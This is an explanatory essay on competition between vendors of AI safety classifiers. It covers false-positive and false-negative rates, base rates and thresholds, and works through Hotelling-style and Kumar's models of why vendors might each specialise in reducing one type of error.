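# Competition between AI safety-classifier vendors and the balance of false positives and false negatives

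## What do safety classifiers do, and what two errors do they make?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, as harmful or harmless. Companies that build chatbots and other products on language models use classifiers to block harmful material. Vendors usually call them guardrails or moderation filters. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers and sorted harmful requests into eleven categories, including chemical and biological weapons, hate speech and self-harm. One test request was about how much cold medicine a person should take so as not to wake up.

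Safety classifiers flag some harmless requests (false positives) and miss some harmful ones (false negatives). A vendor can improve its product by reducing either error. Economic theory gives some reason to expect that competing vendors will each work on only one of them, which raises the worry that harmful requests will go undetected.

### Where the classifier sits

The vendor supplies the classifier, the customer builds it into a product, and the end user sends requests to that product. The oil company Shell, for example, is a customer that chose Microsoft's classifier for its staff, who are the end users. According to Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, Shell runs the classifier on a platform where staff generate text and images, and the classifier checks each input and output before anything reaches them.

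A classifier can check the requests sent to a language model, the model's answers, or both. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, checks both. If the classifier flags an end user's request, the end user gets a prepared message and the system discards the language model's work on the request. If the request passes, the classifier checks the language model's answer. The system replaces a flagged answer with the prepared message or masks its sensitive parts, and it sends an answer that passes unchanged. AWS's customer pays only for the classifier's check when a request is blocked, but pays for both checks and the language model's answer when the answer is blocked. AWS also lets customers use the classifier without any of the language models it hosts, so they can buy the classifier and the language model from different firms.

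Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a similar check on both prompts and answers, and two ways harmful text can get through. When a product streams its answer, the end user sees each piece as the model finishes it, and the stream stops only once the classifier detects something harmful. If the classifier is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error notice that the customer's software has to check for. An error rate measured on a test set would not count these misses.

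Some systems check only the user's request, not the model's answer. In the tests for *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, a 2026 benchmark of high-risk medical queries, the classifier returned a standard refusal to any query it judged unsafe and passed the rest to the language model, whose answers were not checked. Failing to flag an unsafe request does not always lead to harm in such a system, because the language model may still refuse it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much of the refusing a classifier does, likewise argues that whether a gap in the classifier's coverage leads to an incident depends on how the model would have responded on its own.

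Not every classifier is for sale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains its own Constitutional Classifiers and uses them with its own models. Waibl and colleagues left these out of their comparison because outside customers cannot install them. Customers can also ask a general-purpose language model whether an item is harmful, instead of using a purpose-built classifier. A general model used as a judge in this way competes with the specialised products, whether or not its developer intended it to.

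### Two error rates and a threshold

A false positive (FP) is a harmless request or answer that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful one that it misses. The FP rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and the FN rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. The detection rate is one minus the FN rate, so a classifier that detects 95% of harmful requests has an FN rate of 5%. Neither the FP rate nor the FN rate gives the share of flagged items that are actually harmful.

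The two errors cause different harms. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that check reasoning models, links a high false positive rate to blocked safe content and a worse user experience, and a high false negative rate to unsafe content reaching users. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) treats false negatives as residual risk and false positives as lost usefulness. It also counts the delay that checks add to every request, harmful or not, as lost usefulness.

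Either error rate is of little use without the other, because a classifier can avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by flagging nothing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* describes a real case in which two text-only classifiers were given 300 inputs through an image channel, ranging from plainly harmful to plainly innocuous. They gave the same output every time because the test software dropped the image before calling them. The results on harmful prompts alone would look like ordinary poor accuracy.

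Test results also depend on which harmless items are used. On ordinary text, one of those classifiers blocked harmful requests 87 percentage points more often than harmless ones. When the harmless requests were hard to tell from harmful ones, the gap shrank to 22 points. The other classifier's gap fell only from 80 points to 71. An FP rate therefore applies to the kind of traffic it was measured on, and a customer whose end users are nurses or security engineers may see a much higher rate than the vendor measured.

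Many classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which content counts as harmful. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that gives each email a probability of being spam. An email scored at 0.75 goes to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5 and to the inbox if it is 0.8. Raising the threshold lowers false positives and raises false negatives. Microsoft's filter grades content as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium as the default threshold for both requests and answers.

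Each threshold yields one pair of error rates, and all the pairs together form the classifier's error curve. Statisticians call it the ROC curve, for "receiver operating characteristic", a name left over from wartime radar. Google's *Classification* marks three points on such a curve for a spam filter:

| Point | Legitimate emails flagged (FP rate) | Spam caught (detection rate) | Spam missed (FN rate) |
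|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 25% | about 75% | about 25% |
| B | about 30% | about 90% | about 10% |
| C | about 40% | about 95% | about 5% |

Point A suits someone who would rather see some spam than lose a business-critical email, although B catches far more spam with a false positive rate only five percentage points higher. C is the better choice if misses do serious harm and false alarms do little.

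Moving along the curve takes almost no effort and only trades one error for the other. A better classifier has a different curve, closer to the corner where both error rates are zero, and building one requires data and training. Readers can't tell from a single published pair of rates whether a vendor with few misses built a better classifier or merely set a low threshold. Researchers address this by fixing one error rate and comparing the other. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set thresholds so that a classifier flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. At that setting, their own classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

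### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. A classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate catches 950 of the harmful requests and misses 50. It also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless requests. Only 950 of its 2,930 flags, or 32%, are correct.

Nothing has gone wrong with the classifier. Harmless requests are 99 times as numerous as harmful ones, so a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the harmful ones. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the FP rate, then

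$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

People who see only *d* and *f* tend to overlook *p*, a mistake that psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how well an intrusion detection system performs.

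The share of requests that are harmful depends on the product and on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee misconduct, estimates that roughly 8% of queries in real traffic are malicious. It calculates that if a detector correctly classified 90% of malicious queries and 90% of benign ones, only 44% of the queries it flagged would be malicious. Single categories are far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and accepted that useful detection means tolerating some false positives.

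The same classifier, with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate, gives very different results at these three frequencies. The figures are averages per 100,000 requests.

| Share harmful | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right | False positives per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 1,999 | 2% | 800 |
| 1% | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 32% | 40 |
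| 8% | 7,600 | 400 | 1,840 | 81% | 4.6 |

If 1% of messages are harmful, this classifier would need a false positive rate just under 1% for half of its flags to be right. If 0.05% are harmful, it would need a rate below 0.05%, which means wrongly flagging about one harmless message in 2,100.

What the errors cost a customer follows from the same arithmetic. Per request, the expected cost is

$$p \times \text{FN rate} \times \text{cost of a miss} \;+\; (1-p) \times \text{FP rate} \times \text{cost of a false positive}$$

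so the frequency of harmful requests weighs on the bill as much as the error rates do. At 1%, the 50 misses cost the customer more than the 1,980 false positives only if one miss is worse than about 40 false positives. At 8% a miss need only be about five times as bad. Two customers can agree entirely on how bad each error is and still worry about different ones, because one runs a homework helper and the other an open forum full of people trying their luck.

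False positives are also easier for a customer to count than misses. The customer can find the false positives by reading the 2,930 flagged requests, but would have to search the 97,070 requests that passed to find the 50 misses.

### Products that divide customers and products that do not

Suppose two vendors charge the same price. The first misses 2% of harmful requests (false negatives) and flags 4% of harmless ones (false positives). The second misses 10% and flags 1%. If 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, the first vendor lets through 80 fewer harmful requests (20 against 100) but flags 2,970 more harmless ones (3,960 against 990). Customers willing to accept more than 37 extra false positives to stop one more harmful request will prefer the first vendor, and the rest will prefer the second. If 8% of requests are harmful, the break-even point drops to about four.

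Economists call this horizontal differentiation: at equal prices, some customers prefer one product and some the other. Machado's example in *Product Differentiation* is Pepsi and Coca-Cola. Under vertical differentiation, every customer prefers the same product at equal prices. Schmutzler (2025), in *Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton*, contrasts style, on which tastes differ, with durability, which has a strong objective side. Of two otherwise identical pairs of boots, everyone would take the pair that lasts longer. Similarly, every customer would prefer a classifier with lower FP and FN rates than its rival at the same price, so the rival could sell only by charging less. The type of differentiation can change. Schmutzler notes that a firm with the worse product may invest in order to make some customers prefer it, and a classifier vendor behind on both errors could do that by overtaking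 its rival on one.

### The conjecture

The conjecture about this market is that competition leads each vendor to specialise in reducing one type of error, and that vendors therefore neglect harmful requests that pass undetected. The first part comes from *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025), which models two competing firms and builds on Harold Hotelling's 1929 work on horizontal differentiation. Kumar finds that when each firm is better at avoiding a different error, each earns more by extending its lead than by catching up on the other error. Kumar includes content filtering among the applications.

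If two vendors specialise in different errors, it doesn't follow that misses (false negatives) are neglected, because one vendor is working on them and customers who care about misses can buy from it. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that too few customers choose that vendor, or that misses harm people who have no say in the purchase. Neglect could also arise without specialisation. If nearly all customers cared mainly about false positives, which they can see, every vendor might compete to lower its false positive rate and have little reason to spend on reducing misses.

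## Why would competing vendors each specialise in one error?

Kumar's prediction draws on a model that was first used to argue the opposite, that competition makes products alike. In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) argued that two sellers competing for the same buyers will move closer together, either in location or in what they sell. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed that this argument was invalid and that sellers move apart in a slightly altered version of the model. Kumar applies the logic of the altered version to error rates.

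### Two shops on a street

Hotelling wanted to explain why a seller who charges a little more than a rival doesn't lose every customer at once. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had argued in 1883 that when two sellers offer the same thing, either can take the whole market with a tiny price cut, so each keeps undercutting the other. Hotelling replied that most sellers have some customers who will stay despite a higher price, perhaps because the shop is nearer, the service suits them, or the owner is a fellow Baptist.

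Hotelling's model spaces buyers evenly along a street. Each buys one unit from whichever of two shops is cheaper once the cost of carrying the goods home is added to the price. In his numerical example, the street is 35 units long and carrying the goods costs 1 per unit of distance. Shop A stands 4 units from the left end and shop B stands 1 unit from the right end. The goods cost nothing to produce. The shops adjust their prices in response to each other until neither can gain from a further change, which happens when A charges 36 and B charges 34. A then serves 18 units of the street and earns 648, while B serves 17 and earns 578.

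Now suppose that B can move. If it sets up 4 units from its end instead of 1, the same formulas give both shops a price of 35 and a profit of 612.5. B's profit has risen by 34.5 and A's has fallen by 35.5. B keeps the customers behind it, who still have no nearer shop, and wins some of those between the shops. Hotelling concluded that B would come as close to A as it could. Buyers would be better off with the shops a quarter of the way in from each end, since nobody would then travel more than a quarter of the street, whereas some travel more than half of it when the shops are crowded together.

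Distance in this argument can stand for any quality on which tastes differ. Hotelling imagined two cider merchants side by side, one selling sweeter cider than the other, whose customers differ in how sour they like it. Each merchant gains by making cider more like the other's. Hotelling complained that "cider is too homogeneous" and saw the same tendency in party platforms, shoes and churches. Applied to safety classifiers, the argument implies that vendors would converge on nearly the same balance of false positives and false negatives.

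Hotelling also noticed that both shops' profits rise with the cost of carrying goods, and remarked that the merchants would do well to make transport as difficult as possible. Expensive travel keeps buyers from switching, so each shop can charge more. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because a shop that moves next door to its rival makes switching easier, as a better road would, and should expect lower prices.

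### Why the shops move apart

Hotelling's prices are stable only if neither shop would gain by cutting its price enough to win every customer on the street. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that shops placed symmetrically around the centre meet this condition only when both are in the outer quarters of the street.

If both shops are 10 units from their ends of the street, they are 15 apart, and Hotelling's formulas still give each a price of 35 and a profit of 612.5. But if A cuts its price to just under 20, its goods cost less than B's even at B's location, after 15 units of carriage. Everyone living beyond B then switches too, because the rest of the journey costs them the same whichever shop they use. A sells to all 35 units of the street and earns almost 700. B then has to cut its price too, and there is no pair of prices that neither shop would want to change.

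Hotelling knew that his formulas failed when the shops were close together. He proposed a different pair of prices for that case in a footnote, but d'Aspremont and colleagues showed that those prices aren't stable either. Without stable prices, the model can't predict the shops' profits, so it can't predict where they would end up once they get close.

They then changed one assumption, making carrying costs grow with the square of the distance, so that a journey twice as long costs four times as much. The model now has exactly one stable pair of prices wherever the shops stand. Each shop always earns more by moving further from the other, so the shops settle at opposite ends of the street.

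A small calculation from their formulas shows why. Shops A and B stand at opposite ends of a street of length 1, and carrying costs equal the square of the distance. Both charge 1, serve half the street and earn a profit of 0.5. If A moves a quarter of the way in, it serves 54% of the street, but the shops compete harder on price because they are closer substitutes. A's price falls to 0.81 and B's to 0.69, so A's profit falls to 0.44 even though it has more customers.

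The price cuts make the move unprofitable. If an authority fixed the price, only the gain in customers would remain, and both shops would move to the middle, as Hotelling expected.

D'Aspremont and colleagues' altered model is a counterexample to Hotelling, but it does not show that rivals always move apart. They report another case, also with carrying costs that rise ever more steeply, in which no stable prices exist. More broadly, they expected sellers to gain by dividing a market into parts in which each has some monopoly power. Kumar's model applies that idea to products that differ in their errors.

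### Kumar's two vendors

In Kumar's model each customer buys one classifier from one of two vendors, and picks the vendor with the lower total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \alpha \times \text{FP rate} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{FN rate} + \text{price}$$

The FP weight α measures how much a customer cares about false positives. A customer with α = 1 cares only about false positives, and one with α = 0 cares only about misses. Kumar assumes that customers are spread evenly between these extremes. Prices are in the same units as the error costs, so to a customer with α = 0.5, a price difference of 0.01 matters as much as a difference of two percentage points in either error rate.

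Because α applies to rates, it also has to reflect how common harmful requests are. If 1% of requests are harmful, a customer with α = 0.5 considers one miss as bad as 99 false positives, so a customer with a middling α can still strongly dislike misses.

Kumar's main case is split dominance, in which each vendor is better on one error. The low-miss vendor has the lower FN rate and the low-alarm vendor the lower FP rate. Let *a* be the FN gap, meaning how far the low-alarm vendor's FN rate exceeds its rival's, and let *b* be the FP gap, meaning how far the low-miss vendor's FP rate exceeds its rival's. As a running example, take these rates:

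| Vendor | FP rate | FN rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-miss vendor | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Low-alarm vendor | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Here *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10.

A customer who chooses the low-miss vendor saves (1 − α)*a* on misses and pays α*b* more in false positives. Writing the vendors' prices as $P_M$ (low-miss) and $P_A$ (low-alarm), the customer is indifferent when the net saving equals the difference in price:

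$$(1-\alpha)\,a - \alpha\, b = P_M - P_A$$

Solving for α gives the indifferent customer:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{a + P_A - P_M}{a+b}$$

Customers with an α below α\* buy from the low-miss vendor, and those with an α above it buy from the low-alarm vendor. Because customers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, α\* is also the low-miss vendor's share of the market.

Each vendor's revenue is its price times its share. A higher price brings in more from each customer but drives some of them to the rival. The low-miss vendor does best, given the other's price, by charging $(a + P_A)/2$, and the low-alarm vendor does best by charging $(b + P_M)/2$. Each therefore follows half of any change in the other's price. Both conditions hold at once only at these prices:

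$$P_M = \frac{2a+b}{3}, \qquad P_A = \frac{a+2b}{3}$$

Putting the prices back into the formula for α\* gives the low-miss vendor a share of $(2a+b)/3(a+b)$, which always lies between one third and two thirds. The revenues follow:

$$R_M = \frac{(2a+b)^2}{9(a+b)}, \qquad R_A = \frac{(a+2b)^2}{9(a+b)}$$

In the example, the low-miss vendor charges 0.067, serves 44% of customers and earns 0.0296. The low-alarm vendor, which has the larger lead, charges 0.083, serves 56% and earns 0.0463.

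These formulas depend only on the gaps, so two vendors with excellent classifiers and small gaps earn less than two with poor classifiers and large gaps. Doubling both gaps doubles both prices and both revenues. If the gaps fall to zero, the revenues do too, which is Bertrand's result for identical products.

Kumar's model avoids the flaw in Hotelling's original. In Hotelling's model, all the buyers beyond a shop prefer it to its rival by the same amount, so a big enough price cut by the rival moves all of them together. In Kumar's model, the strength of the preference changes steadily with α, so a price cut wins customers a few at a time. The same is true in the version of Hotelling's model where carrying costs rise with the square of distance. Kumar's model shares that version's mathematics for prices, with the sum of the gaps, *a* + *b*, in place of the distance between the shops.

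A vendor can set itself apart from competitors by cutting its false-negative rate without giving anything up, because its product gets better for every customer who minds misses at all. By contrast, a shop that moves to the end of the street to get away from a rival loses some customers in return for higher prices.

### Why each vendor invests in its stronger error

Suppose the low-miss vendor can cut one of its error rates by 0.02 (two percentage points). The results below, calculated from the formulas, also show the effect of letting its FP rate rise by the same amount.

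| Low-miss vendor's change | Its price | Rival's price | Its share | Its revenue | Rival's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0.083 | 44% | 0.0296 | 0.0463 |
| FN rate cut from 0.05 to 0.03 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 47% | 0.0376 | 0.0476 |
| FP rate cut from 0.30 to 0.28 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 46% | 0.0277 | 0.0377 |
| FP rate raised from 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.073 | 0.097 | 43% | 0.0316 | 0.0550 |

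The vendor's revenue rises by 27% if it cuts its false-negative rate, where it already leads. If it instead cuts its false-positive rate, where it trails, its revenue falls by 7%, even though more customers buy the improved product.

The loss comes from the rival's price cut. If the low-alarm vendor kept its price at 0.083 after the low-miss vendor cut its FP rate to 0.28, the low-miss vendor would have no reason to change its own price. Its share would rise to 51% and its revenue to 0.0342. But the low-alarm vendor has lost customers and has less of an advantage to charge for, so it lowers its price. The low-miss vendor has to lower its price too, and once prices settle, it earns less than it did before it improved.

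When the low-miss vendor cuts its FN rate instead, its rival's reaction increases its revenue. With the rival's price held at 0.083, the low-miss vendor's revenue would rise to 0.0346, almost exactly as much as the cut in false positives would have brought. However, the low-miss vendor now charges more for its larger lead, which lets the low-alarm vendor raise its price, and the low-miss vendor can then raise its own again. Its revenue ends at 0.0376. Nearly all of the difference between the two investments comes from the rival's price response.

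The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The low-miss vendor's revenue changes with the two gaps as follows:

$$\frac{\partial R_M}{\partial a} = \frac{(2a+b)(2a+3b)}{9(a+b)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial R_M}{\partial b} = \frac{(2a+b)\,b}{9(a+b)^2}$$

Both expressions are positive whenever both gaps are positive. The low-miss vendor therefore gains when it cuts its FN rate, which widens *a*, and loses when it cuts its FP rate, which narrows *b*. The low-alarm vendor likewise gains from cutting its FP rate and loses from cutting its FN rate. This gives Kumar's theorem that each vendor should invest in reducing the error on which it already leads. Kumar's proof also assumes that the FP gap is larger than the FN gap, but the algebra holds without this assumption.

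Under the formulas, for small changes, a vendor's gain from extending its lead on one error is always more than three times its loss from closing the gap on the other. In the example, it is four times as large. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to specialise, though one that improves its weaker error anyway loses fairly little.

The model also implies that a vendor gains by making its weaker error worse. In the table, raising the low-miss vendor's FP rate from 0.30 to 0.32 increases its revenue to 0.0316. In the absurd extreme where it flags every harmless request, with an FP rate of 1, it would charge 0.30, keep 35% of the market and earn 0.106, more than three times its original revenue. Customers in the model still buy from it because they must buy from somebody and the low-alarm vendor has raised its price to 0.55. The theorem is therefore best read as a claim about the direction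 of the incentive for vendors with tolerable products. Few real vendors would sabotage a classifier to reduce price competition, but many might leave a weakness unfixed for years.

A vendor can also specialise by changing its threshold, which costs less than improving its classifier. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false positives, and both changes raise the low-miss vendor's revenue. If a new threshold moved that vendor's FN rate from 0.05 to 0.04 and its FP rate from 0.30 to 0.33, its revenue would rise from 0.0296 to 0.0365. Kumar's theorem concerns investments that reduce one error while leaving the other unchanged, but the pricing formulas apply to this case too. Vendors' published error rates could therefore diverge without any vendor having done research on a particular error.

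Kumar begins with vendors that already lead on different errors, but the same formulas suggest how two identical vendors could come to do so. Suppose both start with an FP rate of 0.20 and an FN rate of 0.10. Nothing distinguishes them, so both earn zero. If one cuts its FN rate to 0.08, it earns 0.0089, and the other earns 0.0022 from customers who care little about misses and want a lower price. The other vendor would then earn more by cutting its FP rate than by matching its rival's FN rate. An FP cut of 0.02 would raise each vendor's earnings to 0.01, whereas matching the FN rate would return both to zero.

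*Markets for Models* (2025) also studies the sale of predictive models, with firms choosing which models to offer a consumer whose interests are aligned with theirs. It divides a model's error into bias (a systematic tendency to miss in one direction) and variance (instability from one set of training data to another), and shows that the market outcome depends on the mix of the two. In this setting, even identical firms serving identical consumers will often choose different models. This gives some support to Kumar's general point that a seller of predictions may have reasons not to copy its rival's model. But false positives and false negatives are a different division of error, so the result isn't evidence about them.

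### Who gains and who pays

Kumar measures the effect on customers by adding up their total costs, meaning the errors they suffer plus the prices they pay. The running example gives these totals:

| Low-miss vendor's change | Cost of errors | Paid to vendors | Customers' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1426 | 0.0759 | 0.2185 |
| FN rate cut by 0.02 | 0.1359 | 0.0853 | 0.2212 |
| FP rate cut by 0.02 | 0.1408 | 0.0654 | 0.2062 |

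The investment in specialisation raises both vendors' revenue. The low-alarm vendor loses some customers but charges the rest more. Customers as a group lose, because the extra 0.0094 they pay exceeds the 0.0067 they save on errors. Kumar still counts the outcome as an overall gain, because payments only move money from customers to vendors, so the total improves by the amount saved on errors.

Closing the gap benefits every customer and lowers customers' total cost by 0.0124, mostly because both vendors cut their prices. The vendors together lose 0.0105, and the low-alarm vendor bears most of that loss, although it did nothing to close the gap.

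The pricing formulas imply that specialisation benefits only customers with α below one third. Everybody else loses, including those who switch to the low-miss vendor. This corrects Kumar's claim that customers at both extremes lose and those who switch gain. When the low-miss vendor cuts its FN rate, it raises its price by two thirds of the cut and its rival raises its price by one third. A customer of the low-miss vendor gains (1 − α) times the cut through fewer misses, which exceeds the price rise only if α is below one third. In the example, the cost to a customer who minds only misses falls from 0.117 to 0.110. The cost to a customer who minds only false positives rises from 0.283 to 0.290, with no improvement in the product. Kumar's conclusion about customers as a group is still correct.

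The first column of the table makes specialisation look better. The cut in the FN rate removes almost four times as much error cost as an equal cut in the FP rate, because the low-miss vendor's customers mind misses most. In this model, specialisation hurts customers through the prices they pay, but it makes their classifiers better at avoiding the type of error they care about. The number of harmful requests that get through across the whole market is a separate quantity, which Kumar doesn't calculate.

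Kumar adds that somebody could pay vendors to work on their weaker error. In the example, the low-miss vendor earns 0.0376 if it cuts misses and 0.0277 if it cuts false positives, so a payment of just over 0.0099 would change its choice. Customers are better off by 0.0150 when it cuts false positives rather than misses, so together they could make the payment and still gain. But they would have to organise first, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

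### What the model takes for granted

Some of the assumptions only keep the algebra short, while others do much of the work. Kumar acknowledges several of them and suggests relaxing them in later research. Together they are:

- There are exactly two vendors. None can enter, and under split dominance both stay in business.
- Customers know both vendors' error rates before they buy, and vendors know how customers' weights are distributed.
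- Customers are spread evenly over all values of α, so those who mind only misses are as numerous as those who mind only false positives.
- The weights on the two errors add up to one for every customer. Somebody who minds misses more must mind false positives less, and a bank has no more at stake in total than a hobbyist.
- Everyone buys exactly one classifier. Nobody goes without, combines two products or builds their own, however high prices go.
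- Vendors compete on price, and each charges all its customers the same amount.
- Supplying a classifier costs nothing, and so does improving one. With free investment, nothing stops the low-miss vendor from cutting its FN rate until it reaches zero.
- A vendor can reduce either error without affecting the other.
- Each vendor sells one fixed pair of error rates. A customer can't buy the classifier and then choose a different threshold.
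- Vendors look only at revenue from a single round of sales. They have no reputation to protect and no future customers to win.
- The only harm that counts is the harm customers weigh when they buy. If a missed request injures somebody else, the injury appears nowhere in the totals.

Customers who mind both errors more or less together, or a vendor that leads on both (strict dominance), change the results considerably.

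Content filtering is only one of Kumar's examples, and the argument would apply equally to a medical test or a fraud detector. The paper contains no data on vendors, prices or customers. Its theorem shows that specialising benefits vendors when the assumptions hold, but does not show whether any market for classifiers meets them.

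## Does the prediction hold when the model's assumptions change?

Kumar's theorem, that each vendor should work on the type of error where it already leads, depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that customers who care more about one type of error care less about the other, and the second is that every customer buys from one of the two vendors. Neither assumption is obviously true of classifiers, and changing them can weaken or even reverse the result.

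Results below without a named source are new calculations from the model's pricing rules, not published findings. Most use the same two vendors as before. The low-miss vendor has a false-positive rate of 0.30 and a false-negative rate of 0.05, and the low-alarm vendor has a false-positive rate of 0.20 and a false-negative rate of 0.10.

### Customers who mind both errors

A bank may have more to lose than a hobbyist from both kinds of error. Kumar allows for this in a second version of the model, in which each customer puts the same weight α on misses as on false positives, and customers differ only in how large that weight is. A customer's cost becomes

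$$\text{cost} = \alpha \times (\text{FP rate} + \text{FN rate}) + \text{price}$$

Only the total error matters now, so at equal prices every customer prefers the vendor with the lower total. Differentiation is therefore vertical. If the totals differ by *D*, the better vendor charges 2*D*/3 and serves the two thirds of customers with the most at stake. The other vendor charges *D*/3 and serves the rest.

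The low-alarm vendor has the lower total, 0.30 against 0.35. It charges 0.033 and earns 0.0222, while the low-miss vendor charges 0.017 and earns 0.0056. Both earn far more when customers disagree about which error is worse, 0.0463 and 0.0296 respectively.

Neither vendor now has a reason to reduce one error rate rather than the other. If the low-alarm vendor cuts either rate by 0.02, its revenue rises to 0.0311. If the low-miss vendor does the same, its revenue falls to 0.0033, because its product becomes a closer substitute for its rival's better one. To earn more, the low-miss vendor must do more than just overtake its rival, which in this example means cutting its total error by more than 0.0625.

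This happens whenever all customers agree on how bad one error is relative to the other, even if they consider one worse. Suppose they all consider a percentage point of misses as bad as five points of false positives. The vendor with the best weighted total then gains five times as much from cutting misses as from an equal cut in false positives, and so does a vendor trying to overtake it. Both would work on reducing misses instead of specialising in different errors.

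Kumar mistakenly claims that vendors with equal totals would both charge the highest price the model allows. By Bertrand's argument, they would instead undercut each other until the price reached zero. Kumar's own formulas also imply this, since 2*D*/3 and *D*/3 both approach zero as *D* does. The correction matters because vendors that could charge the maximum for identical products would have a strong incentive to copy each other.

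Real customers are probably a mixture of some with opposed weights, as in the main model, and some with equal weights. Kumar considers such a market, finds that prices are highest when all customers have opposed weights, and says the general results hold as long as a non-trivial share do. The finding about prices is right, but the theorem about investment is more fragile than Kumar suggests. The table shows the change in a vendor's own revenue when it cuts one of its error rates by 0.02.

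| Customers who weigh both errors equally | Low-miss vendor cuts misses | Low-miss vendor cuts false positives | Low-alarm vendor cuts misses | Low-alarm vendor cuts false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +27% | −7% | −2% | +19% |
| Half | −27% | −32% | +28% | +35% |
| All | −40% | −40% | +40% | +40% |

When half the customers are in each group, the vendor with the lower total error gains from reducing either type of error, and the other vendor loses from reducing either. Cutting misses was the low-miss vendor's best investment in the main model, but here it lowers that vendor's profit. It brings the vendor's total error closer to its rival's, so customers who care about both errors see less difference between the products, and the rival has to cut its price to keep them. In this example, cutting misses stops being profitable once about 12% of customers weigh both errors equally.

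The prediction therefore holds only if nearly all customers disagree about which error is worse, rather than about how much errors matter.

### A vendor that is worse on both errors

Kumar concludes that under strict dominance the weaker vendor leaves the market. That is true only when its two gaps are of similar size.

In the main model, where the weights add up to one, suppose the better vendor has a rate of 0.05 for both errors, while the weaker vendor has a false-positive rate of 0.25 and a false-negative rate of 0.10. A customer who cares only about false negatives gains 0.05 by choosing the better product, and one who cares only about false positives gains 0.20. The better vendor does best by charging the second kind of customer a high price, which lets the weaker vendor sell to the first kind at a low price.

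Let *g* be the larger of the two gaps (here 0.20, for false positives) and *h* the smaller (0.05, for misses). Working out each vendor's best price against the other's gives

$$P_{\text{better}} = \frac{2g-h}{3}, \qquad P_{\text{weaker}} = \frac{g-2h}{3}, \qquad \text{weaker vendor's share} = \frac{g-2h}{3(g-h)}$$

The weaker vendor charges a positive price and has some customers whenever *g* is more than twice *h*. In the example, the better vendor charges 0.117, and the weaker vendor charges 0.033 and keeps 22% of the market.

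Kumar misses this by reusing a formula from the split-dominance case, where the customers with the lowest α buy from the first vendor. When the first vendor leads on both errors, but by more on false positives, the customers with the highest α want it most, so the formula assigns each vendor the other's customers. Elsewhere, Kumar proves half of the right condition, that the weaker vendor can earn revenue when its false-positive gap is less than half its false-negative gap. The same holds with the errors swapped.

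The swapped version changes Kumar's advice to the weaker vendor. In one of Kumar's examples, the better vendor has an FP rate of 0.10 and an FN rate of 0.05, and the weaker vendor has rates of 0.50 and 0.35. Kumar says that if the weaker vendor works on lowering its FN rate, it earns nothing until that rate is below 0.05. Under the corrected condition, it starts to earn once the rate drops below 0.25.

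A surviving weaker vendor brings specialisation back. These are the revenues in the first example after a cut of 0.02:

| Vendor | Revenue before | After cutting misses | After cutting false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better vendor | 0.0907 | 0.0931 | 0.0994 |
| Weaker vendor | 0.0074 | 0.0128 | 0.0055 |

The better vendor gains most by improving on the type of error where its lead is largest. The weaker vendor gains by reducing misses, where it is nearly as good as its rival, but loses by catching up on false positives. Without intervention, the two would move toward split dominance, with the weaker vendor eventually ahead on misses and the better vendor still ahead on false positives.

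When the gaps are closer in size, so that *g* is less than twice *h*, the weaker vendor does sell nothing. The better one can then charge *h*, since even its least interested customer stays at that price. Kumar puts the price at half of that, but a vendor charging *h*/2 could raise its price without losing any customers. At a price of *h*, the dominant vendor's revenue depends on the smaller of its two leads, whereas Kumar says it no longer depends on the vendor's error rates. In the example with rates of 0.10 and 0.05 against 0.50 and 0.35, the dominant vendor leads by 0.40 on false positives and 0.30 on misses, so it earns 0.30. A small cut in its false positives would add nothing to that, while a cut of 0.02 in its misses would add 0.02. A vendor that is comfortably ahead therefore has reason to reduce the type of error on which its lead is smaller.

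### One error curve, and two free alternatives

The main model lets a vendor reduce one type of error without changing the other. Suppose instead that both vendors sell essentially the same classifier and can choose only its threshold. Let the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1, halfway between the two centres, gives FP and FN rates of 16% each.

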